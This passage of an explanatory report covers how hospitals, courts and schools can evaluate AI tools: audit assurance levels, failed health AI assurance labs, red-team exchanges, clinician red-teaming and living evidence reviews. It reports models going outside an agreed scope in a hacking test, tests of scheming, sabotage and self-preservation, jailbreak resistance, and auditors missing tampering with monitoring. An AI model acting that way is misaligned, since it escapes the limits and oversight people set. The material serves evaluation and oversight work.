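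| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside key systems, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The company ran the sampled safety tests as it described, and the system tested is the one it released | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditors would probably notice a major change | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
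| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper appeared, and Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest. They call the cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that do this sort of testing, including METR and Epoch AI, and would gain from more demand for audits, so their case for audits should be checked carefully. But the levels are useful whoever proposed them, because each one makes clear what the auditor may have missed.

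The levels cover how a developer handles risks such as misuse, model theft and harmful behaviour. Even a perfect AAL-4 audit of OpenAI would not show that a tutoring product built on its model teaches anything, or that Epic's prompt gets the medication list right. A school could use an AAL-2 audit to confirm that a developer's safeguards exist and that the developer follows its own rules before a release, but it would need other evidence to decide whether to buy a product.

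One of their proposals would help buyers at any level. Audit reports should state the conditions under which the findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. For example, a certificate for a medical chatbot could name the model version and become void when the vendor replaces it. Most certificates run for a fixed period, which is convenient but has little to do with how often the software changes.

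### Objections to relying on evaluators

Even the lightest audit costs $300,000 or more, which is too expensive for a single hospital, let alone a small school district. But thousands of institutions can share one result, and repeating a test is much cheaper than designing it. Running all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model in computing, not counting staff or the work of building it. The cost is therefore a good reason for institutions to share evaluations rather than forgo them, though who should pay remains an open question.

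A developer that pays for its own evaluation can look for a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose its next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods before staff can move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. These rules are sensible and other industries have similar ones, but most are still only proposals for AI. Until they are in place, a buyer can at least check whether an evaluator has ever published a bad result about one of its funders.

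Money and good intentions can't fully make up for short access to a system. If an evaluator tries a system 300 times and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual rule, for 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of tries). A hospital that uses the system 20,000 times a year could then have about 200 serious failures, and even this assumes that the 300 tries resembled real use. "We found no evidence of a problem" is therefore a much weaker statement than "there is no problem", and a report that gives the number of tries lets the reader work out how much weaker.

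The strongest objection for hospitals, courts and schools is that evaluators usually test a bare model, or a different configuration from the one these institutions will get. Brundage and colleagues describe two versions of this problem. In "portfolio blindness", an auditor examines a company's flagship model and readers assume that the result also covers its cheaper or customised models. In "configuration drift", the model stays the same while the company changes the instructions, filters or data sources around it. Product vendors then make further changes of the same kind. Testing the model is still useful for ruling products out, since a product built on a weak model starts at a disadvantage. But for choosing between two products built on good models, only tests of the products themselves are of much use, and these are still uncommon.

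### What became of health AI assurance laboratories

American hospitals nearly had a national system for such tests. At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a network of laboratories to vet AI tools before hospitals bought them. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes the network as diverse and independent, with certified laboratories. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories across the country, and officials under President Biden promoted the idea until the last days of his administration.

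Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes how CHAI abandoned its plan for laboratories to vet AI tools. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. CHAI had dropped the plan by early 2025 but did not announce the change until June. Anderson now calls the idea a misstep. He says hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already had than about vetting new ones, and that one of the country's richest hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

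Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* states that CHAI had certified two laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Fierce Healthcare's version is probably more reliable, since it interviewed Anderson about the collapse and gives much more detail. The closest thing to a working laboratory was a May 2025 partnership in which two medical schools supplied patient data so that the company BeeKeeper AI could test heart-failure algorithms from different vendors.

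CHAI then turned to partnerships with companies that sell tools for managing AI. It called them assurance resource providers, and in February 2026 it asked them to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. A hospital that sees CHAI's name in a vendor's brochure should ask what the connection is, because neither membership, partnership nor the old certification means having passed a test.

Federal officials attacked the plan after CHAI had already abandoned it. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". They accused the previous administration of giving CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups.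 CHAI never had that power, as O'Neill himself stressed to Politico. Two federal officials had sat on its board without a vote, and both had left in July 2024. The worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable, though, since Microsoft and Amazon were members and sold their own AI. Both companies quit CHAI after the article.

At a session in June 2026, HHS leaders reported that the health sector still wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). Smaller efforts have met part of this need. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for tools that predict heart disease. The National Institutes of Health ran a pilot on AI assurance with MITRE, a non-profit that operates federal research centres, but the project concerns AI in research and doesn't vet products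 for hospitals. In July, CHAI started a programme to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*).

Some states are setting up "sandboxes", supervised trials in which companies can try out health AI, often under relaxed rules. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), an interview published on 2 December, Anderson argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. A sandbox could supply some of that proof if the state requires a comparison group and publishes failures as well as successes. Otherwise, it would mostly give the vendor another customer to cite when selling its product.

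## Red-team exchanges and shared incident records

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a system gets things right. *Red-teaming* means searching for ways it fails or causes harm. The name comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker, but the testers don't have to be hackers. For example, a pharmacist who tries to get a drafting tool to leave out a drug is red-teaming it.

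Sharing such failures in a *red-team exchange* could suit hospitals, courts and schools, because many of them use the same few products, so a fault that one finds probably affects others. But so far the best-documented exchange is between two AI companies, and the fullest shared record mostly covers invented citations in court filings.

### The steps of an exchange

Suppose two hospitals use the same tool to draft discharge summaries and agree to red-team it together. They first decide which version to test, which failures to look for (such as missing drugs and invented medical history), and which systems the testers must leave alone. Each hospital then gives the testers access, ideally to a copy of the tool that holds invented patients and can't reach real records. They also need to decide whether to leave the vendor's safety filters on, which tests the tool as their doctors use it, or turn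 them off to learn more about the underlying model.

The search is mostly clinical work. Doctors and nurses write cases they expect the tool to mishandle, and save every input and output with the date and version. People who didn't write the cases then grade the drafts against a written definition of failure, because doctors may disagree about whether leaving a detail out of a summary is a serious omission.

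Next, the hospitals tell the vendor what they found and give it time to fix the problem before telling anyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers, and centres that pass each report to everyone it affects. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a hospital could in principle do the same for the products it uses. Once the vendor announces a fix, the hospitals rerun the failed cases. They should also add new cases of the same kind, since a fix may cover only the exact examples in the report.

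A model may go outside the scope agreed for a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a routine test of models' hacking skills on simulated networks. The instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 cases of models going outside the scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. A hospital or court that tests a tool should therefore use a copy that can't send messages, file documents or open websites, unless the test is about those abilities.

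### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that sit outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

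| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | The best results, slightly ahead of o3 | o3 close behind, the others further back |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini did best |
| Answering factual questions without web access | Refused up to 70%, and were often wrong when they did answer | o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
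| Avoiding scheming, or covert misbehaviour, in staged situations | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

Buyers also face the choice in the third row. For a judge's clerk, a refusal is usually better than an invented case, but a tool that refuses 70% of questions is hardly worth paying for. A product that can look things up may do much better than these models did.

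OpenAI warned, with good reason, against treating the results as an exact comparison. In one test of the first kind, OpenAI replayed to Claude, unchanged, difficult conversations that human testers had found by working against particular OpenAI models. This gave Claude an advantage, since the conversations targeted those models' weak points and Claude may have others that nobody tested. Grading errors also affected the results. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

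Anthropic tested in simulated situations whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none seemed seriously misaligned and o3 was the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI's own jailbreak tests had put o4-mini ahead of Claude. The best reason for companies to exchange tests is that the same model can look safe in one company's tests and less safe in another's.

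VentureBeat oversimplified when it told corporate buyers that reasoning models resist jailbreaks while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 are open to misuse. The reasoning model o4-mini was also open to misuse, and Opus 4 schemed more with its reasoning on.

It is hard to tell how much the exercise changed. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said flattered users less, made things up less and resisted misuse better. But OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings largely matched work already under way, so they may have confirmed its priorities more than changed them. OpenAI's side-by-side results cover only the older models, so they don't show whether GPT-5 fixed the failures Anthropic found. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a later free tool called Petri, in which AI agents build test situations for other models. Petri makes such tests easier to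 repeat, but it is less clear what Anthropic changed in Claude because of the exercise.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the tests covered general behaviour, not medicine, law or teaching. Schools can still borrow the idea of OpenAI's "tutor jailbreak" test, in which a user tries to get the answer out of a model instructed to withhold it. Teachers know how pupils would attempt this, and could try the same on a homework product before the district buys it.

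### Clinicians' red-teaming of ChatGPT

Professionals can do this kind of testing without a developer's help. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical staff to stress-test ChatGPT on realistic medical tasks, such as summarising a note or writing to a patient. The researchers collected answers to 376 prompts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later added GPT-4o, which came out after the event. Six people with medical training reviewed the answers.

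Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, a category that covered inaccuracy, bias and breaches of privacy as well as safety. An answer could count as inaccurate because it was longer than the user had asked for. The reviewers flagged 71 answers (4.7% of the total) as potentially harmful to a patient if someone followed them.

The kinds of failure are more useful for a hospital to know than the percentages. Models added invented details to medical notes without saying so and cited real papers that had nothing to do with the claim. In one case, the note recorded devices to prevent blood clots, but the model said the patient was getting no such treatment. When the researchers changed only a patient's race, advice about pain treatment sometimes changed too. Some letters revealed a diagnosis to people who had no right to know it. Chang and colleagues found that such errors were often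 subtle and took a long time to check, so a doctor who skims a draft before signing it would probably miss some of them.

Newer versions gave inappropriate answers to 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably. The paper gives this as 21.5%, which is the share of all 376 prompts. It is 29% of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably. Each version answered each prompt only once, and models' answers vary from run to run, so some of the 81 might have changed without any update. GPT-4o gave 77 inappropriate answers and GPT-4 gave 62, a gap small enough to be chance.

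Other medical researchers have taken up the method. *The PIEE Cycle* (2025) sets out a red-teaming procedure for clinical decisions, and *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (2026), a systematic review, found red-teaming in seven of the studies it covered. Published exercises by teachers or court staff are much harder to find. In schools the nearest equivalents are informal, as when a teacher noticed that a tool was penalising pupils still learning English.

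### Why a red team gives no failure rate

The 20.1% is the share of bad answers to questions from people who were trying to expose bad answers, and more determined testers would have got a higher figure from the same models. The systematic review repeats it as a finding about model responses "in medical contexts", which readers could easily take to mean that ChatGPT gets one medical question in five wrong. Chang and colleagues defend the figure as reasonable because their prompts imitated the clutter of real notes, and because earlier studies of everyday tasks had found 17–18%. They may be right about those models, but a red team can't establish it, because estimating a rate requires a sample of ordinary cases.

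A red team needs only one confirmed example to refute a vendor's claim that a failure never happens, however the testers found it. A team that finds no example hasn't proved the claim, since it may have looked in the wrong places.

Many red-team reports nevertheless give an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that got the system to misbehave. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that people often compare such rates when they shouldn't. They say two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately. They find that red-team studies often make comparisons like one between two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one, which are different measures.

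Reported attack success rates often differ because testers make different numbers of attempts. Suppose a trick works 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once per question will report a 2% success rate, while one who tries it 50 times per question and counts any success will report about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Without changing the system, a vendor could switch from the second method to the first and announce that the success rate had fallen from 64% to 2%.

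Findings also go out of date when the vendor patches the product. If a hospital keeps warning staff about a fault after it has been fixed, it wastes their attention, and they may ignore the next warning. Each finding therefore needs someone responsible for rerunning the failed cases after a patch. Even if those cases now pass, the patch may have broken something else.

### The record of invented cases in court

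Shared incident records are the passive form of red-teaming, in which people write down failures that happen rather than looking for them. The best known is the AI Hallucination Cases database, started in April 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It collects court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

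Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where AI use was only alleged. Charlotin states on the database's page that it doesn't track all fake citations. It misses fakes that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, and those that a judge noticed but let pass.

The count can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. For example, 2,000 cases would be 1% of 200,000 filings but only 0.01% of 20 million.

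Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries in October for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The first group may make more mistakes, use AI more, or get caught more often. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a similar list for the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). People without lawyers account for 64% of its entries, but Lee warns that this doesn't establish who errs more. Some of the entries are only suspected AI errors.

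The database is also a poor guide to choosing software. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most.

It is also uncertain whether the problem is shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the drop in cases, and he doesn't think there are that many, all things considered. Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now but says it is still significant.

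The fall may not be real. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 in late December 2025. The total is now 2,334, with 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has added about 230 older cases since the year ended, about a third of the December total. Similar late additions to the third quarter of 2026 could wipe out its apparent drop.

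Scientific publishing has an example of a better count. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. Because Yin checked the papers directly instead of relying on complaints, the audit could pick up errors that editors had missed. It found that moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the invented references. A court could do the same on a small scale by checking every citation in a few hundred randomly chosen filings.

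Software might help with the checking, but it also makes mistakes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, working in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were right. The second figure is implied by its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the two rates. Newer models probably do better, but part of the difficulty was that the checkers couldn't access commercial legal databases, and a better model alone won't solve that.

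### Channels for sharing failures

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of the industry-backed non-profit Frontier Model Forum, agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and plan a trial with other AI developers. What they share is confidential, so outsiders can't check the Forum's claim that sharing has made the models safer. The agreement also covers only the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it would not cover a discharge letter that omits a drug.

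Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing among peers from formal reports to an authority after a defined event. The advice also applies outside the AI industry. If a doctor catches a wrong dose in an AI draft before signing it, nobody has been harmed and there may be nothing to report formally, but other hospitals would still want to know. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit such near misses better, and that people stop sharing if they fear it will lead to penalties or lawsuits.

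Hospitals in the United States can report errors in confidence to patient safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law keeps most of that material out of lawsuits. They must also report deaths and serious injuries that medical devices may have caused. Software that only drafts letters may not count as a device, so confidential reporting is probably more useful for its errors.

The closest model is in cybersecurity, where information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) collect reports of attacks from members in one sector and warn the other members, usually without naming the victim. American hospitals have Health-ISAC, and the Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, including school districts. Hospitals, courts and school districts do not yet seem to have an equivalent for routinely sharing reports of AI product failures. The public AI Incident Database covers every field, but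 it relies on press reports and so favours failures that interest journalists.

### What institutions without specialists can contribute

Hospitals, courts and schools can supply realistic cases and people who can recognise a wrong answer, both of which AI developers lack. They can do this without knowing how a model works, but they need to write failures down in a form that people elsewhere can use.

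| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Product, version if known, and date | They can check whether they have the same version and whether a fix has come since |
| The task and the kind of failure, without names or personal details | They can look for the same failure in their own work |
| Who noticed it, and how | They learn whether ordinary checking would catch it |
| Roughly how many times staff used the tool that month | It supplies the denominator that the court database lacks |
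| The vendor's reply and the result of a retest | They know whether the warning still applies |

Suppose a hospital records that in March its staff noticed a blood thinner missing from four of about 900 drafts. The true rate is at least four in 900, and probably higher because staff probably missed some. If ten hospitals shared similar entries, they would have a strong case to put to the vendor, and a hospital about to buy the tool would know what to look for.

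Courts can start most easily, because their rulings are mostly public and Charlotin already collects them. Judges can make each entry more useful by asking which tool produced the error and recording the answer in the order. They would also have to include incidents involving judges. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), in a version with figures to April 2026, cites a count of 1,345 incidents, 16 of which involved judges. School districts have fewer staff for this and must protect pupils' privacy, so a regional body or a state education department would probably have to keep their record.

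Using other people's findings takes less work than producing them. Before signing a contract, a district or clinic can take a dozen failures that others have reported, write its own examples of each kind and try them on the product in an afternoon. If the product fails, the vendor has something specific to fix. A product that passes all twelve may still fail in ways the buyer didn't test. Security specialists should test whether an outsider could break into the product or extract records from it, and the buyer should ask the vendor for the specialists' latest report.

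## Living evidence reviews

No school district can read the hundreds of papers on AI and learning that appear each year, so it needs someone to read them and work out what they show overall. Researchers do this in a *systematic review*, which follows fixed rules. They write down their question and methods in advance, search several databases, and screen the results, often thousands of titles, for studies that fit. They then record each study's details and findings, judge how likely its design was to bias the result, and combine the remaining findings. If the studies measured similar things, they may do a *meta-analysis*, which averages the results and gives more precise studies more weight.

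Systematic reviews are careful but slow. More than a year often passes between the search for studies and publication, as Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) note in *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63% of 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions from Cochrane, an international network that specialises in systematic reviews of health care, had not been updated. For the rest, the median time to an update was 57 months, and few of the AI models on sale today will still be in use that far from now.

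### What makes a review living

In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed that authors keep a review online and revise it as new research appears. Elliott, Synnot and colleagues argue in *Living systematic review* (2017) that this matters most in fields where evidence is emerging rapidly, current findings are uncertain and new research could change people's decisions. AI in hospitals and schools meets all three conditions.

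A *living evidence review* is one whose authors commit to a routine for updating it, rather than revising it occasionally. They repeat the search on a schedule, which Cochrane takes to mean monthly. They say in advance what will trigger a new version, such as a fixed date or a study that could change the conclusions. Each version gives its search date, so readers can tell which studies it could have included. The authors should also say when they will stop. Song and colleagues planned to consider retiring their living review if the evidence became conclusive, the question stopped mattering to decisions, a year of searching found nothing new, or funding ran out.

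The review's timetable suggests how hard it is to stay current. The team searched for studies up to 2 April 2025 and planned to update the review for the following twelve months. They published the first version on 27 January 2026, 300 days after the search date and about two months before the last planned update.

### How often authors update them

Many reviews that call themselves living are no more up to date than ordinary ones. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covered 76 living reviews found by April 2021, and the median review had two versions. That figure overstates how often the reviews were updated, because *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, which appears to use the same collection, counts published protocols as versions. A review with a protocol and a first edition therefore already has two. Of the 19 reviews that had a planned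 interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without another update. None carried a retirement notice, so readers could not tell a finished review from an abandoned one.

The covid-19 pandemic was the biggest test of living reviews. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found 97 living reviews about the disease, only 34 of which had ever been updated. Seven of the nine reviews from the first half of 2020 had an update, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021, although the later ones had also been out for more than a year.

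*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews that Cochrane published on covid-19. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates. The researchers checked 16 of the reviews that were still officially living against a separate, well-kept list of trials. The reviews were missing 119 of the 241 trials that met their own criteria. The median time from search to publication was 152 days. In interviews, six authors blamed lost funding, fading commitment, editorial delays and the burden of screening search results. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions it received before October 2021 within three months, but it published none of the 13 it received later that quickly.

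Frequent updating is possible where an institution pays for it. The Pan American Health Organization's living review of covid-19 treatments was updated 48 times and grew from 44 studies to 924 randomised trials, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026).

An overdue review may still be right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. Of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of the main outcome, only eight changed the conclusion. Changes were more common for covid-19, where six of Cochrane's 12 updated living reviews reported a changed conclusion. Authors may be quicker to update when they expect a change, so half is probably too high for living reviews in general. AI seems closer to covid-19 than to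 the average medical question, because both AI research and AI itself keep changing.

### The EPPI Centre's map of language models in health care

The EPPI Centre (2026) at University College London produces a living review of research on language models in health and social care, funded by the UK government. The Centre calls it a *map*, an organised inventory of studies. Software searches a large index of research papers for new ones that resemble those already included, and a researcher decides whether each one belongs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reads the full text of most of them and labels the task, kind of model, area of health and patients studied. A hospital considering a tool for discharge summaries can filter the map for studies of summarising.

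Version 11 has 996 coded reports. Another 2,104, which are solely about training staff or answering exam or patients' questions, are in a separate section with only basic labels. The Centre set them apart so that they wouldn't swamp the studies of clinical and social care, which it expected to matter more for decisions.

The Centre publishes its search dates, so its speed is easy to check.

| Version | Searched up to | Published | Days between |
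|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 September 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 114 |
| 9 | 28 November 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 91 |
| 10 | 4 February 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 85 |
| 11 | 24 April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 67 |

All four gaps are shorter than the median of 152 days for Cochrane's covid-19 reviews, and they are shrinking. But readers usually consult the map some time after a version is published. Someone who used it on 29 June 2026, the day before version 11 came out, was relying on a search 145 days old. Version 11 also left out 96 eligible reports that were still waiting for assessment or coding.

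Some of the Centre's rules make the map slower to include new studies or less specific. Since August 2024 it has excluded preprints, so a study appears only after a journal has published it, by which time the model it tested is often more than a year old. The map also groups models by family, with a single label for everything from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. A hospital therefore can't use the label to separate studies of GPT-5 from studies of the much weaker GPT-2.

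The Centre has disclosed the limits of its use of AI. GPT-4o was unreliable at identifying the type of health service and at handling commentary articles, so the Centre dropped the service-type label and removed the commentaries. Each record also shows whether people assigned its labels alone or with AI, which lets readers check a few.

### Counting studies and judging them

A map lists and sorts studies, while in a *synthesis* reviewers judge the studies and work out what they show together. A map might list 40 studies of AI-written summaries and three of AI in social care, but the 40 might all be small tests on invented patients and the three might be good randomised trials. A map helps a hospital find studies and see which uses have been studied a lot or not at all, but it can't show whether a tool works. For this reason, the EPPI Centre plans a critical review to go with its map.

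A team at Stanford University keeps a repository of research papers on AI in schools, which works much like a map, and reviews the strongest of them. Walker, Fesler and colleagues published the latest review in November 2026. It covers only *causal studies*, which can show what a tool changed. Most are randomised trials, and the others are quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare similar groups without assigning people to them at random.

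The team started with 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026. Only 201 were trials or quasi-experiments. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rated 185 of these on eight points, such as whether the groups were similar at the start, and rejected any paper that got the lowest mark on any point. That left 81, and the team added 16 papers it had found later, which Gemini hadn't rated. Researchers then read all 97 and accepted 32. Adding the 20 from the team's first review, in March 2026, brings the total to 52.

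The repository more than doubled between the two reviews, from 818 papers to 1,686, but the number of studies that can show whether a tool helps rose by only 32. A school board that saw only the total might therefore overestimate how much is known. Most of the 32 studies took place in universities. Five of the new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, while the March review had no such studies.

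### What changed between March and November

In March, the evidence on general chatbots such as ChatGPT looked discouraging for schools. In an experiment with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did better during practice. But on an exam taken without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. The Stanford team concluded that purpose-built educational tools can be more effective than general chatbots.

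By November, the evidence was less simple. In a US trial with 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, those who studied an unfamiliar subject with ChatGPT for three days scored higher than those who used other resources. In another, with 211 undergraduates, the advantage on a knowledge test remained a week later. In a third, with 199 college students, students learned more when a chatbot's feedback gave the answer and an explanation immediately than when it offered hints first.

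Walker and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how students use the chatbots, and that asking for an explanation may help more than asking for finished work. This is plausible, but the evidence is still thin. In the trial with 211 students, those who mostly asked for explanations kept more of their gains, but nobody assigned them to do so, and they may have been keener to learn. The new trials also involved American undergraduates, while the Turkish one involved teenagers. A district that warned teachers about chatbots after reading the March review would have no good reason to withdraw the warning, though it might now add some advice on how students should use them.

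The table shows five of the new studies that took place in schools.

| Tool | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coursemojo in reading lessons | 2,045 sixth-graders in 12 US schools, not randomised | About 8 points higher on Tennessee's state reading test |
| Coursemojo in reading lessons | 2,771 sixth-graders in 13 US schools, not randomised | 10.5 points higher on Texas's state test, with no significant difference on a second test |
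| An AI tutor added to a mathematics practice program | 6,997 pupils in 20 US schools, randomised | Slower practice, and no overall gain on a later test |
| Google's Gemini in half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, randomised | Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, and more for pupils who were already ahead |
| A GPT-4o assistant for teachers | 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in Türkiye, randomised | Average scores unchanged, but pupils were less motivated and confident, and those with weaker teachers scored lower |

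Coursemojo is the program that Sumner County, Tennessee, kept after its trials, and some reading scores are now available. They are encouraging, but the schools or teachers that used the program may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. A district would also need to know how widely scores vary on each test to judge whether eight points is a large gain.

The last study in the table would have been easy to miss in a review limited to pupils' own use of AI. In that study, teachers in Turkey mostly used the assistant to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their pupils became less motivated, even though they weren't told that the teachers were using AI. An earlier trial in England found that ChatGPT saved science teachers 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, with no loss of quality in the plans. A school that looked only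 at the time saved would have missed any effect on the pupils.

Many of the 32 studies are too small to show that there was no benefit, so when they report "no significant difference", it mostly means that the researchers couldn't tell. For example, Walker and colleagues cite an experiment with 50 student teachers in Germany as finding no immediate gain in learning. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, three times the one in Sierra Leone. It would need nearly 240 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gain the size of Sierra Leone's, and more if whole classes were assigned together.

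### When the underlying studies are bad

A living review can add new studies every month and still be wrong if the studies are biased in the same direction. Suppose a type of AI tool has no effect, but weak comparisons and unpublished failures mean that the average published study reports a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. If each study has a standard error of 0.3 and the results differ only by chance, a meta-analysis of 50 studies will give an estimate of 0.4, give or take 0.08. Adding 150 more studies of the same kind will narrow the margin to 0.04, but the estimate will still be 0.4 when the true effect is zero.

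Something like this seems to have happened in research on AI in education. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of the subject found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious faults, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some of the underlying studies didn't measure learning. Others compared pupils who had extra teaching with pupils who had none. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than classmates who had no sessions.

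The 14 papers have more than 3,000 citations. O'Neill also found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, which would discourage researchers with disappointing results from submitting them. Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Barshay that all the meta-analyses are flawed. His claim goes further than the audit, which didn't cover the other 25.

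However, a broader analysis points the same way. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. They found strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After they corrected for it, the average effect was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

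This average probably lies between 0.000 and 0.323, so it could be close to zero. The *prediction interval*, the range where a new study's result would be likely to fall, runs from −1.521 to 1.908. The average pupil would drop to about the 6th percentile at the bottom of that range and rise to about the 97th at the top. A district using one tool in its own schools is in the position of a new study, so the average is almost useless for predicting its result.

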